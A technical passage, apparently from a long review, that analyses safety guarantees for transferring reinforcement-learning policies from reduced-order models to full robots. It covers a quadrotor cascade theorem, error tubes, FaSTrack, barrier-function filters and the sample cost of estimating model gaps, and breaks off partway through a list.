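For the 2026 experiment, Rabiei and colleagues added the safety constraint. PPO maximised the reward minus λ times the safety cost. After each iteration, λ rose if the measured cost exceeded 0.025 and fell, though never below zero, if the cost was lower. The trained policy then flew with a proportional-derivative pitch loop whose natural frequency ω ranged from 2 to 12 radians per second and damping ratio ζ from 0.2 to 1. They tested each pair of values from 100 starts, with the vehicle level, 1 to 8 metres along the horizontal axis, and moving at up to 1 m/s in each direction.

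Vehicles left the safe set only at settings with both ω ≤ 5 and ζ ≤ 0.6. At each of the other settings, none of the 100 vehicles did, which still allows a true failure probability of up to about 3% at 95% confidence. The mean pitch error was also largest where ω and ζ were both low.

The authors take this as validation of the theorem. The result agrees with the direction of the theorem's prediction, but nearly any account of the problem would predict that a sluggish, oscillating pitch loop causes trouble. When the reference is constant, the pitch error follows a linear recursion, and α cannot be smaller than the factor by which the error's slowest component shrinks per step. That factor is 0.98 for ω = 2 and ζ = 0.2, in the corner where the failures occurred. For ω = 2 and ζ = 1 it is 0.93, so the theorem multiplies the reference changes by at least 13.7. This second loop is slow, but it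 produced no failures. A likely reason is that a well-damped loop does not overshoot its reference. Overshoot is what matters when the goal lies on the edge of the safe set, and the theorem has no term for it.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of D. The authors say this would be difficult because the references come from the same closed loop that has to track them. They leave methods for guaranteeing a small D to future work.

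### Two conditions that the experiment does not meet

The first condition is noise. As explained earlier, the printed quadrotor equations contain none, so no finite L exists for them.

Rabiei and colleagues support their assumption by citing *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* (Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad, 2018), which bounds the distance between two Gaussians in proportion to the difference of their means. But the noise must act in every direction in which the means can differ, because, as Devroye and colleagues point out, two Gaussians confined to different lines or planes are at distance 1. Gusts that changed only the horizontal velocity would not be enough for the quadrotor, because the pitch error could then be calculated exactly from the vertical velocity. L also depends on the order of the calculation. In the quadrotor equations, the new position follows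 from the new velocity, so gusts in the velocity carry over to the position and L stays finite. If a simulator computed the position first and added the gusts to the velocity afterwards, L would be infinite again.

The second condition concerns the training constraint. The theorem needs the *sum* of the safety costs to be at most δ. The experiment instead compared δ = 0.025 with the discounted costs divided by the number of steps,

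(1/T) Σ γᵗ·c(s(t)), with γ = 0.994.

Discounting reduces the weight of a violation from 1 to 0.30 over 200 steps, although the paper justifies it on the grounds that γ is close to one. This raises the number of unsafe steps allowed per 200-step run from five to as many as 15, if they come at the end. The division by T matters far more, because it turns the constraint into a limit on the share of unsafe steps, and a policy can meet that limit while leaving the safe set in every run.

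Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) had already derived the correction in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*. For a run with steps 0 to T, limiting the average cost to δ/(T + 1) instead of δ guarantees a failure probability of at most δ. They also give a discounted version. For the quadrotor's constraint over 200 steps, the same reasoning lowers the limit from 0.025 to about 0.00004.

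A limit this strict may leave no policy that satisfies it. Paternain and colleagues can guarantee that one exists only if some policy fails with probability at most δ/(T + 1). *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead constrains the probability of safety directly, again with a multiplier that rises and falls during training. A simpler remedy is to simulate the trained policy many thousands of times in the reduced model, which takes little compute, and replace δ with the measured failure probability plus its statistical margin. This works because the transfer theorem uses the constraint only to limit the failure probability in the reduced model.

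### The value of the bound

Neither paper computes its bound for the quadrotor. The figures below are a new calculation, not Rabiei and colleagues', and depend on an assumed noise level.

Let gusts add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.05 m/s to each velocity component at every step. Near hover, a pitch error of one radian would shift the mean of the next velocity by Δt·F/m = 0.05 × 9.81 = 0.49 m/s, and smaller errors shift it in proportion. The formula for two Gaussians then gives

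L = 0.49/(0.05 × √(2π)) ≈ 3.9 per radian.

*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) shows that the slope 1/√(2π) is exact in the limit of small shifts, so no smaller value works.

Now let the vehicle start level, tilt to 22.5 degrees and return to level. This is about the least that a policy can do to get moving. The reference changes by 0.39 radians twice, so D = 0.79, and e₀ = 0. With the first-order inner loop at a gain of 20 per second, α = e⁻¹ = 0.37 and β = 1, and the transfer term is

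L·β·D/(1 − α) = 3.9 × 0.79/0.63 ≈ 4.9.

The theorem thus bounds the probability that the vehicle leaves the safe set by 4.9 plus δ, which is vacuous because it is above 1. The manoeuvre also leaves the vehicle moving, and stopping it takes an equal tilt the other way, which doubles D and brings the transfer term to almost 10.

An infinite gain gives α = 0 and a transfer term of 3.1, which is still vacuous.

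Even calculating the total variation distance exactly, instead of bounding it with the inequality, would give almost no information about safety. For references fixed in advance, the exact Gaussian formula applies to the whole sequence of velocities, and at infinite gain it gives a distance of 0.993 between the two systems. The physical difference is modest, because the full vehicle does what the reduced one does, one step late. During the tilt it flies 0.19 m/s slower, so if the tilt lasts a second it ends up 19 centimetres behind. Whether 19 centimetres matter depends on how far away the boundary is. The total variation distance measures only how well an observer who recorded the velocities could tell the two systems apart, and here the observer could do so almost every time.

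Reducing the transfer term to 0.01 at infinite gain would require limiting D to 0.0026 radians, or 0.15 degrees of pitch change over the entire run. Otherwise, the gusts would have to be stronger, changing the vehicle's velocity by about 15 m/s every twentieth of a second.

### Why a faster inner loop is not enough

A higher gain reduces α, but the term βD remains, and β cannot fall below 1 for an inner loop of this kind. Suppose the pitch exactly matches a constant reference and the policy then commands a new angle. In the reduced model, the new angle takes effect within the current step. In the full system, the pitch at that moment still results from earlier commands. The loop has had no time to act, so the tracking error equals the whole change in the reference, regardless of the gain.

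Rabiei and colleagues recognise that β = 0 would require the inner loop to have the next reference in advance, which depends on a state the policy has not yet seen. They suggest that a more elaborate controller might predict the policy's commands. The 2026 pitch loop includes a modest version of this, a feedforward estimate of how fast the reference is moving, which lets the pitch follow a steadily moving reference with no lasting error. But the estimate comes from past references, so it does not help with the first step of a new movement.

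Gusts create a further difficulty, because the policy reacts to them. Take the policy from earlier that commands a horizontal acceleration of −2p − 2.9v, where p is the displacement from the goal and v the velocity, and let the vehicle hover. A gust that changes the velocity by w changes the commanded acceleration by about 3.0w at the next step, and hence the reference by 3.0w/9.81 radians. The average change of the reference is therefore proportional to σ, while L is proportional to 1/σ. In their product σ cancels:

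L · E|θ*(t+1) − θ*(t)| ≥ 3.0·Δt/π ≈ 0.048 per step.

Stronger gusts blur the difference between the two systems but also make the references jump more, to the same degree, so adding noise to reduce L does not help here. Even with an infinite gain, the transfer term for a hovering vehicle exceeds 1 after 21 steps, about one second, at any noise level.

### A delay in the reduced model

The unavoidable part of the error is a one-step delay, which the designer knows about beforehand and can include in the reduced model, so that each commanded pitch takes effect one step later there too. This adds one variable, the previous command. The relevant error is then the distance between the pitch and the *previous* reference. For the first-order loop, this error satisfies the same kind of inequality with the same α but with β = α, and the transfer term becomes α·L·D/(1 − α), which now goes to zero as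 the gain grows. The table compares the two models for the tilt to 22.5 degrees and back, with σ = 0.05 m/s.

| Gain K (per second) | α | Transfer term, original reduced model | Transfer term, reduced model with one-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 32 | 29 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 3.1 | 0.02 |
| infinite | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |

The delay makes a vacuous bound meaningful, though still weak, at a gain of 60 per second, the highest in the 2024 plots. At a gain of 100, the transfer term for ten seconds of hovering in gusts falls from about 10 to roughly 0.07.

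Real motors cannot achieve such gains for large commands. Turning the vehicle by 22.5 degrees from rest to rest within one 0.05-second step requires a moment of nearly 13 newton metres. A one-kilogram quadrotor with rotors 15 centimetres from its centre can produce about 1.5 newton metres at hover thrust. When a command requires more than the motors can produce, the pitch lags by more than the first-order formula predicts, so the last rows of the table hold only for small or gradual changes of the reference.

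One could also add the pitch equation to the reduced model. For the 2024 quadrotor, this removes the error completely because the policy then trains on the full simulator. That is practical when it adds only one variable, but it would defeat the purpose of a reduced model for a machine whose inner dynamics take a lot of computation to simulate.

### Slower references

Penalising rapid changes of the command during training, as Rabiei and colleagues propose, reduces C but not necessarily D. A tilt to 22.5 degrees and back has D = 0.79 whether it takes a tenth of a second or ten seconds, so spreading it over more steps does not change the safety bound. The bound improves only with smaller tilts or fewer reversals.

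Slower *flight* does reduce tilt. Covering the same distance in twice the time takes a quarter of the acceleration and, near hover, about a quarter of the tilt, so D is inversely proportional to the square of the flight time. Reducing the transfer term from 3.1 to 0.01 this way requires flying about 17 times more slowly. This estimate excludes the policy's reactions to gusts, which continue for as long as the flight lasts.

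The bound that grows with the square root of the number of steps helps more when the reference changes gradually, because it sums the squared velocity errors. If the reference covers its 0.79 radians in equal steps over ten seconds, this bound is 0.43 at a gain of 20 per second and 0.27 at an infinite gain, compared with 4.9 and 3.1. Using it requires a bound on the mean *squared* tracking error. The papers' stability assumption bounds only the mean error, but for the first-order loop, whose pitch equation contains no noise, the same recursion also bounds the squared error.

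## Safety margins, error tubes and simulation functions

With an infinitely fast inner loop, the quadrotor's tilt manoeuvre leaves the full vehicle 19 centimetres behind the reduced one, yet the total variation distance between the two is 0.993. The cascade theorem of Rabiei and colleagues uses total variation, which does not reflect how short a distance 19 centimetres is. An engineer would keep the reduced vehicle more than 19 centimetres from every obstacle.

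Wasserstein-1 distance measures how far apart the vehicles are, but it does not by itself bound the probability of a collision, because the function that equals 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere jumps at the boundary. Adding a safety margin makes such a bound possible.

### The margin argument

Couple the two systems' states at time t so that their average distance equals W₁(t), the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two state distributions. If the full system is in an unsafe state, then either the reduced model is within a distance m of the unsafe set or the two states are at least m apart. By Markov's inequality, a distance that averages W₁(t) reaches m with probability at most W₁(t)/m. Hence

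Pr_F(unsafe at t) ≤ Pr_R(within m of the unsafe set at t) + W₁(t)/m.

Replacing the jump with a ramp that falls from 1 at the boundary to 0 at distance m gives the same bound, because the ramp has Lipschitz constant 1/m.

In the earlier contracting example, κ = 0.9 and the one-step error is w = 0.001 m, so the average distance between the two systems never exceeds w/(1 − κ) = 0.01 m. With a margin of 0.5 m, the second term is 0.02 at each time step. A union bound over 200 steps gives a total of 4, which is vacuous. Reducing the total to 0.01 would require a margin of 200 m.

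Part of this loss comes from treating each time step separately instead of following a single coupling through the run. Under such a coupling, two states a distance d apart have an expected distance of at most κd + w after one step. If κ is at most 1, the quantity d(t) + w(T − t) never rises on average, and Ville's inequality bounds the probability that it ever reaches the margin m by its starting value divided by m. For two systems that start in the same state, this bound is wT/m, which equals 0.4 over 200 steps. The bound is no longer vacuous, but reducing it to 0.01 still requires a margin of 20 metres.

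The rest of the loss comes from averaging. A Wasserstein-1 distance of 1 centimetre cannot rule out that the two systems agree exactly in 98% of runs and are half a metre apart in the other 2%.

Now suppose that, in every outcome, the one-step error is at most 0.001 m and the contraction by 0.9 holds. Then d(t+1) ≤ 0.9·d(t) + 0.001, and the distance never exceeds 0.01 m. A margin of 1 centimetre is enough for a run of any length, without lowering the probability of the guarantee. Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate give the general form in *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (2016). If the same random source drives both systems, their noise terms never differ by more than c, and the dynamics shrink distances by a factor L, then the states stay within c/(1 − L) of each other. The noise itself may be unbounded, because the bound depends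 only on the difference between the two noise terms. Their example feeds the same inputs to both systems. If a policy reads each system's own state, L has to be the contraction factor of the system and policy combined.

Margins also reduce performance. The quadrotor's goal lies on the edge of its safe set, so a margin of 1 centimetre makes it hover just short of the goal and lose almost no performance. With a margin of more than 10 centimetres, it never receives the bonus for being near the goal.

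### Error tubes

An error tube is a region around the reduced model's trajectory that the full system is guaranteed not to leave. In the example above, its radius follows from

r(t+1) = κ·r(t) + w.

The designer enlarges every obstacle by r and trains the policy to avoid the enlarged obstacles. The probability that the full system ever becomes unsafe is then at most the probability that the reduced model ever touches an enlarged obstacle.

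The error tube's radius settles at 1 centimetre for κ = 0.9 but reaches 5 metres after about 230 steps for κ = 1.02. κ depends on the policy, and neural-network policies often have a κ that is too large to be useful or that nobody can compute.

Running the reduced model on the vehicle's computer during the flight, and giving the policy that model's state instead of the vehicle's, takes the policy out of this calculation. A separate tracking controller keeps the vehicle close to the model. The tube's radius then depends only on the tracking controller, so the policy can be arbitrarily steep or discontinuous. The policy also receives exactly the kind of inputs it received in training, so its failure probability in the reduced model carries over unchanged. The disadvantage is that only the tracking controller can respond when a gust pushes the vehicle off course, because the policy does not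 receive the vehicle's state.

### Simulation functions and interfaces

Girard and Pappas (2006), in *Hierarchical Control using Approximate Simulation Relations*, developed a general theory of this arrangement. An interface is a rule that turns the reduced model's action into an input for the full system, given the states of both. A simulation function V assigns a number to each pair of states, and it must meet two conditions, which *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances* (2020) restates:

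- V is at least as large as the distance between the two systems' outputs (their positions, say);
- under the interface, V decreases whenever it is larger than γ(‖u_R‖), where u_R is the reduced model's action and γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero.

V can therefore never rise above both its starting value and the level set by the largest action, so

output error ≤ max{ V at the start, γ(largest ‖u_R‖) }.

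This is an error tube whose radius depends on how strongly the policy acts.

For linear systems, Girard and Pappas (2008), in *Approximate hierarchies of linear control systems*, give a procedure for computing the simulation function, the interface and the reduced model itself. Let the full system be ẋ = Ax + Bu with output Cx, and let hats mark the same quantities in the reduced model. The interface has the form

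u = R·û + Q·x̂ + K(x − P·x̂),

where P·x̂ is the full state that corresponds to the reduced state x̂. If the matrices satisfy P·Â = AP + BQ and Ĉ = CP, the error e = x − P·x̂ obeys

ė = (A + BK)e + (BR − P·B̂)û.

K makes the error die out, and the designer chooses R to reduce the disturbance that each new action causes.

Suppose the full model is a cart whose motor sets its acceleration, and the reduced model is a point at position p̂ that moves at exactly the commanded velocity v̂. The interface sets the cart's acceleration to −4(p − p̂) − 4(v − v̂), in metres and seconds, where p and v are the cart's position and velocity. If the policy may command any velocity between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s, the cart can be at most 0.18 m from the model, even if the command jumps at random at every instant. The error reaches this limit half a second after the policy reverses from a long run at full speed. Staying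 within the limit can require accelerations of up to 4.1 m/s², so a weaker motor would need a gentler interface and a wider tube.

In this example, P·x̂ represents a cart at rest at position p̂, so e is not zero even when the cart follows a steady command perfectly. *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations* (2026) allows a more flexible comparison, e = x − P·x̂ − S·û, where the extra term must not affect the output (CS = 0). For the cart, S can be chosen to subtract the commanded velocity from the actual one, so e is zero in steady motion. The proof also includes a check that the interface's input stays within the full system's limits. For nonlinear systems, *Approximate Simulation-based Hierarchical Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) constructs reduced models and interfaces from a function that certifies the full system's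 stability, but its guarantee holds only while the states stay within a certain region.

### FaSTrack

For most nonlinear vehicles, nobody has a formula for V. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed computing the tube numerically, and its journal version (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to tubes that grow with time. Both papers treat tracking as a game between two players. One controls the full vehicle and tries to stay close to the reduced model. The other controls the reduced model and the wind, and tries to increase the distance between the vehicle and the model.

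The computation works with the relative state r, which consists of the difference between the two models and any remaining variables of the full vehicle. For each r, it finds the largest error that the opponent can force when both sides play as well as possible:

V(r) = the worst case over the opponent's strategies of the smallest achievable value of max over t of ℓ(r(t)),

where ℓ measures the tracking error. If the vehicle plays its best strategy, V never increases along the trajectory. A vehicle that starts where V takes its smallest value therefore stays in that region, and the region is the tube. Inside it the vehicle may use any controller, but at the edge it must switch to the optimal one.

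| | Car | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Full vehicle (simulated) | 5 state variables | 10 state variables |
| Reduced model | 3 variables, constant speed | 3 variables, velocity up to 0.5 m/s per axis |
| Grid for the computation | about 55 million points | about 6 million points for each horizontal axis |
| Computing time | about 23 hours | about 12 hours |
| Size of the tube | 0.065 | 0.9 m |

The car's actual error stayed below 0.05 in a simulation with random disturbances. The quadrotor's error stayed within the tube even in worst-case wind. The figure of 0.9 m is hard to interpret. The error measure is the largest squared coordinate, and its value of 0.3 corresponds to 0.55 m along each axis, so 0.9 m may be the distance to the corner of the box.

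This method can handle about five variables at most, because the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. The quadrotor was feasible only because its model near hover splits into three independent parts with at most four variables each, which a legged robot's model does not. The grid's numerical error also affects the tube, and the authors cover this error with a small tolerance. The tube is computed assuming that the wind never exceeds 0.1 m/s.

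FaSTrack suits learned policies well because it computes the error tube against an opponent that may use any control within the reduced model's limits. The tube therefore holds for every policy whose outputs are clipped to those limits, even after further training. However, the failure probability measured in training still applies only if the policy reads the reduced model's state. If the policy reads the vehicle's true position instead, the vehicle still stays within the tube around the model, but the model follows trajectories that it might never have followed in training.

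### Barrier functions designed on reduced models

Barrier functions allow the controller to read the real vehicle's state. A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models*, Molnar and Ames (2023) use the standard condition

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function, often just a constant rate times h. (This α is unrelated to the tracking factor of the cascade theorem.) The condition lets h shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so a system that starts in the safe set never leaves. If h is the distance to a wall and α is 1 per second, a robot two metres away may approach at 2 m/s and a robot 10 centimetres away at 0.1 m/s. A safety filter takes the action that some other controller wants and changes it as little as possible to meet the condition.

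Safety filters are easy to build for a reduced model that takes velocity as its input, but a real robot does not reach the commanded velocity at once. In *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*, Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021) prove that the robot stays safe if it tracks the safe velocity fast enough, and demonstrate the method on a Segway, a drone and a four-legged robot. *Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025) restates the condition for a surgical robot. The velocity error must shrink at least as fast as M·e₀·exp(−λt), where e₀ is its initial size, and λ must be greater than α.

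The reason is easy to see for a robot near a wall. With the tracking error, the barrier condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −αh − M·e₀·exp(−λt), which integrates to

h(t) ≥ exp(−αt) · (h(0) − M·e₀/(λ − α)).

The robot is safe if it starts at least M·e₀/(λ − α) from the wall. This distance is 0.2 m when M = 1, the initial error e₀ is 0.6 m/s, λ is 4 per second and α is 1 per second. If λ is below α, the error decays more slowly than the barrier, and the argument gives no safe starting distance.

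Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models*, combine barriers with simulation functions. Their V bounds the squared difference between the reduced action that the controller wants and the one the robot actually performs:

V ≥ ρ · ‖actual − wanted‖² and dV/dt ≤ −λV + ι,

where ι is zero if tracking is perfect in the long run. They subtract V from the reduced model's barrier and use B = h − V/μ for the full robot. Its safe set excludes a robot that is close to the wall and still moving too fast towards it, a state that the reduced model considers harmless. The reduced controller has to meet a stricter barrier condition with an extra term ‖∇h‖²/b (for a model that takes velocity as its input). The robot then stays in the new safe set if

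λ ≥ α + bμ/(4ρ).

A tracking error can reduce dh/dt by at most ‖∇h‖ times its size. The extra term offsets all but at most b/4 times the squared error, and the decrease of V offsets the rest. If tracking is imperfect in the long run (ι > 0), or the reduced dynamics are wrong by up to δ, the guarantee covers only a larger set, in which h can fall below zero by up to (σδ²/4 + ι/μ)/α. The designer can make σ small, but only by adding another term, ‖∇h‖²/σ, to the condition on the controller, which makes the robot's behavior more conservative.

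In the quadrotor simulation, the vehicle avoided the obstacle with α = 0.5 and 1 but hit it with α = 2. The filter also ran on ARCHER, a physical hopping robot. With α = 0.4, ARCHER avoided all obstacles even though the person steering it by joystick ignored them. Nobody verified the theorem's conditions on the robot. When V and the tracking controller are unknown, the paper recommends starting with very small α and b and increasing them until the robot performs well enough. That is sensible engineering, but it does not prove that the resulting α is safe.

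Some safe sets of a reduced model have no counterpart on the full system. *Lifting Safety Through Reduced-Order Model Architectures* (2026) characterises when a counterpart exists. It also finds obstructions in mechanical systems both to the existence of a counterpart and to tracking a reduced model.

The desired action can come from a neural network that is not safe by itself, because the filter corrects any action that would violate the barrier condition. But the theorem assumes that the filtered command is a locally Lipschitz function of the state, and V must still bound the tracking error as that command changes. Suppose the tracking controller removes velocity errors at a rate of 10 per second, the robot's commands stay below 0.5 m/s, and the filtered command changes by at most L m/s per metre. Because the command changes as the robot moves, the lasting velocity error can be as large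 as 0.5·L/(10 − L). This is 0.06 m/s for L = 1 and 4.5 m/s for L = 9, which is too large to be useful, and there is no bound from L = 10. The three-layer network described earlier has a provable Lipschitz constant of 125, well above that limit. So a barrier theorem that needs V does not hold for an arbitrary learned policy, whereas FaSTrack's tube does.

### Margins in distance and in probability

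Real disturbances often have no upper limit, and then no error tube can contain the error in every outcome. Haesaert and colleagues handle this with two tolerances. I write ε_out for the largest allowed difference between the outputs and δ_step for the probability, at each step, that the difference exceeds ε_out.

 A relation between the two systems collects the pairs of states whose outputs differ by at most ε_out. For every action in the reduced model, the interface must supply an input for the full system such that some coupling keeps the next pair in the relation with probability at least 1 − δ_step. Their theorem then gives, for a run of N steps,

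Pr_F(safe) ≥ Pr_R(stays at least ε_out inside the safe set) − (1 − (1 − δ_step)^(N+1)).

The extra factor in the exponent accounts for the random starting state. The designer therefore tightens the specification by shrinking the safe set by ε_out and requiring a higher probability of staying in it. With ε_out = 0 the formula reduces to the coupling bound in total variation, and with δ_step = 0 it describes an error tube.

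Allowing both a small error and a small probability of exceeding it can greatly reduce the margin. Suppose the full system adds a Gaussian disturbance with a standard deviation of 1 mm at each step, the reduced model omits it, and the combined system contracts by a factor of 0.9 in every outcome. If only the average disturbance size of 0.8 mm is known, a failure budget of 0.01 over 200 steps requires a margin of 16 metres. If the distribution is known to be Gaussian, the disturbance exceeds 4.06 standard deviations with probability 0.00005 at each step, or 0.01 over the whole run. Excluding those cases gives a tube of 0.00406/(1 − 0.9) metres, or about 4 centimetres. This is still cautious because it is calculated as if every disturbance pushed the same way. In a linear system, a margin of about 9 mm would be enough.

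The theorem covers every control strategy for the reduced model, including learned ones, as long as the actions stay within the range for which the designer computed ε_out and δ_step. The refined controller keeps a copy of the reduced state and updates it using information about the noise from the full system's measured state. If the two states leave the relation, a recovery controller takes over, and the run counts as a failure under the theorem.

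Haesaert and colleagues test the method on models of heated buildings. In the smaller one, they approximate a noisy model of two rooms and the outdoor temperature by a noiseless model of the rooms alone, with ε_out = 0.16 degrees and δ_step = 0.073. Over 200 steps, the theorem's probability term exceeds 0.999999, so the guarantee is vacuous. They instead reset the reduced state after every excursion and count the excursions. They expected at most 15 and observed 4. The noise matrix printed in the paper implies a rate of about 0.025 per step, or 5 excursions, so most of the gap between 15 and 4 comes from a cautious calculation of δ_step.

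The larger case is an office model with five state variables, reduced to two. The air temperature must stay within 0.5 degrees of its nominal value for half an hour, or six steps. ε_out is about 0.20 degrees, so the reduced model has to stay within 0.30 degrees, and δ_step is 0.01. The certified probability of staying within the limits is 0.684. In 100,000 simulated runs, the full model stayed within them 99.9% of the time.

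| Source of the difference | Loss in probability |
|---|---|
| Shrinking the safe set by ε_out | 0.141 |
| Computed value below the simulated one for the reduced model | 0.017 |
| Error of the grid used to compute the controller | 0.098 |
| Six steps at δ_step = 0.01 | 0.059 |
| Total, from 0.999 to 0.684 | 0.315 |

Almost half of the loss comes from the margin in distance. A learned policy would avoid the grid error, because its safety in the reduced model can be estimated from simulated runs. With the 85.8% measured there and a statistical margin of 0.4 percentage points, the certificate would rise to about 0.80. It would still allow a failure rate of 20% for a system that fails in one run in a thousand.

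Both tolerances add up along a chain from reduced model to detailed simulator to hardware, just as the two gaps in return do.

### Tubes and barriers learned from data

When a tube is too hard to compute, one can fit it to simulated runs. *Deep Learning Tubes for Tube MPC* (2020) trains networks to predict the tracking error and the width of a tube around it. *Dynamic Tube MPC* (2024) learns the tube from many parallel simulations and lets its width depend on the planned trajectory, so a gentle manoeuvre gets a narrower tube. For a hopping robot, models given only a short history of the motion predicted tubes that were too wide at some times and too narrow at others.

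The fitted width is a quantile, so the tube is expected to contain the error in a chosen share of cases, which is a much weaker guarantee than a tube the system never leaves. If a 95% tube fails independently at each step, only about 1 run in 30,000 stays inside it for 200 steps. In practice failures tend to cluster, so more runs stay inside, but a union bound that limits the probability of leaving the tube to 0.01 over those 200 steps requires the 99.995% quantile at each step. The quantile is also fitted to the trajectories in the training data, and a policy trained later may produce different ones.

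*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes barrier methods that filter the policy's actions and others that add barrier terms to the training objective. Adding a term to the objective discourages safety violations but doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will avoid them.

During training, *CBF-RL* (2025) applies a filter to a reduced state, such as the position of a robot's centre of mass. It uses a discrete-time barrier condition because a real controller holds each command for a whole time step. A policy trained this way can learn to avoid actions that the filter would change. But if the filter is absent at deployment, nothing enforces the condition in states where the policy learned it badly.

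If the filter stays on, it can replace contraction. Suppose the filter lets the distance h to an obstacle shrink by at most 10% per step in the reduced model, and the full system's next position is always within 1 mm of the reduced model's prediction. Then h(t+1) ≥ 0.9·h(t) − 0.001, with h in metres, so h never falls below −1 cm, and enlarging the obstacle by 1 cm restores safety. This margin matches the tube for κ = 0.9 but does not require two copies of the system to approach each other. The 1 mm bound must hold for every state that the omitted variables can reach, which again depends on the inner loop.

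*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the barrier as well, from recorded safe and unsafe states, and includes a condition of this kind that depends on the error of a learned dynamics model. It also bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within a finite time. One version of this bound requires a hard limit on how far the barrier's one-step change deviates from its mean, and another requires only a limit on how often large deviations occur.

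The tracking rate λ can also be estimated from data. In *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025) train a network to estimate it for the built-in velocity controller of a UR5e robot arm, and use a Chernoff bound to limit how often the arm violates the assumed decay. This replaces a hand-tuned α with a measured value. But the bound does not limit the share of runs that contain a violation, and a single slow response near an obstacle can be enough to cause a collision. Simulation-gap functions, which use data to bound the mismatch at each state, also raise the question of how far a finite sample can support a claim about every state.

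## Estimating the gap with and without data from the full system

Every bound so far requires a value for the one-step error, either ε in total variation or w in Wasserstein-1. If the full system is a detailed simulator, an engineer can reset it to any state and sample the next one as often as computing power allows. Hardware yields far fewer samples, and only from the states it reaches. Before the first hardware test, the engineer has no hardware samples and must infer the error from simulators alone.

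### What samples can show

Estimating the total variation distance between the next-state distributions of the reduced model and the full system from samples requires an assumption, for example that noise of a known size smooths both distributions, or that both belong to a family with few parameters. Suppose an engineer draws 1,000 next states from each system. If both distributions are continuous, no two of these 2,000 points coincide, so the total variation distance between the two samples is 1 even when the systems are identical. A better estimator cannot fix this in general. For example, the uniform distribution on an interval is at distance 1 from a distribution that puts equal probability on N points picked at random from that interval, but samples from the two are indistinguishable until a point repeats, which takes roughly √N draws. Since N can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number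 of samples is enough for every pair of distributions.

On a finite state space the problem is only one of cost. In their paper on wireless networks, Tao and colleagues count the samples needed at each state and action. Rewritten for total variation, their theorem asks for

K ≥ ln(2/α) · S²/(2η²)

samples from each system to estimate the distance to within η at confidence 1 − α, where S is the number of states. With the quadrotor's four retained variables divided into 10 intervals each, S is 10,000, and η = 0.01 at 95% confidence requires 1.8 trillion samples. Most of that is avoidable. The average error of an empirical distribution is at most ½√(S/K), so 100 million samples from each system bring the average error of the estimate down to 0.01. (The stated confidence also seems to cover one next-state probability at a time, although the proof needs all of them to be accurate together.) The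 grid introduces an error of its own, because it hides any difference between the systems that lies within a cell.

An accuracy of 0.01 is still far too coarse for safety, since a 200-step run can require ε to be at most 0.00005. Even if the systems could differ only through one recognisable event, such as a slip, it would take about 60,000 trials without a slip to confirm that limit with 95% confidence at a single state and action.

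Wasserstein-1 distance can be estimated from samples, but the error shrinks slowly as the number of samples grows. With n sample points in a d-dimensional cube of side 1, the distance from a typical point to the nearest sample is roughly n^(−1/d), and probability has to move about that far to turn the true distribution into the sampled one. Above two dimensions, the error shrinks at this rate, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples in four dimensions and 4,096 times as many in twelve. The estimate is too high on average, so it tends to err on the side of caution.

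Two methods avoid the slow convergence of Wasserstein estimates in high dimension. If the reduced model has no noise, only one coupling exists, and the Wasserstein-1 distance is the average distance between its prediction and the full system's next state. The error of an average over n samples shrinks as 1/√n in any dimension, provided the distance has finite variance. If both systems are simulators with noise, the engineer can feed the same random gusts to both. The shared gusts define one coupling, so the average distance between the two outcomes is an upper bound on the Wasserstein-1 distance. Nobody can replay a gust on hardware, so only the first method works there.

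All of this applies to one state and one action. A bound over all states also requires samples close enough together that the error cannot grow much between them. The table gives the number of points in a regular grid.

| State variables | Example | 10 values per variable | 100 values per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pendulum: angle and angular velocity | 100 | 10,000 |
| 4 | Planar quadrotor, reduced model | 10,000 | 100 million |
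| 12 | Quadrotor in three dimensions, full state | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |

At a million simulated steps per second, simulating one step from each grid point takes 12 days for the coarse 12-variable grid and about 30 billion years for the fine one. Both times must be multiplied by the number of actions and the number of repetitions. Unless the inner loop confines the omitted variables to a small range, the relevant dimension for a reduced-order model is that of the full system, because the error depends on those variables too.

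A designer who cares about only one policy can avoid the grid by averaging the error over the states that the policy visits. But a designer who can run the policy on the full system can also measure its return and failures directly, so estimating the kernels is worth the effort mainly when the policy does not exist yet or will still change.

### Simulation-gap functions

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, take the covering approach. Their full system is a detailed simulator with unknown noise, and their simple model is deterministic and has the same state variables. In earlier work, they measured the gap as if the simulator were deterministic too. They ran the resulting controller 1,000 times from one starting point on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in Gazebo, and 44 runs ended in a collision.

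A simulation-gap function g(x, u) bounds the difference between the model's predicted next state and the *average* next state in the simulator, for each state x and input u. Each state variable has its own g. The construction has four steps.

1. Choose sample states so that every state lies within a distance r of one of them. From each sample, run the simulator N times with each of finitely many inputs and average the results.
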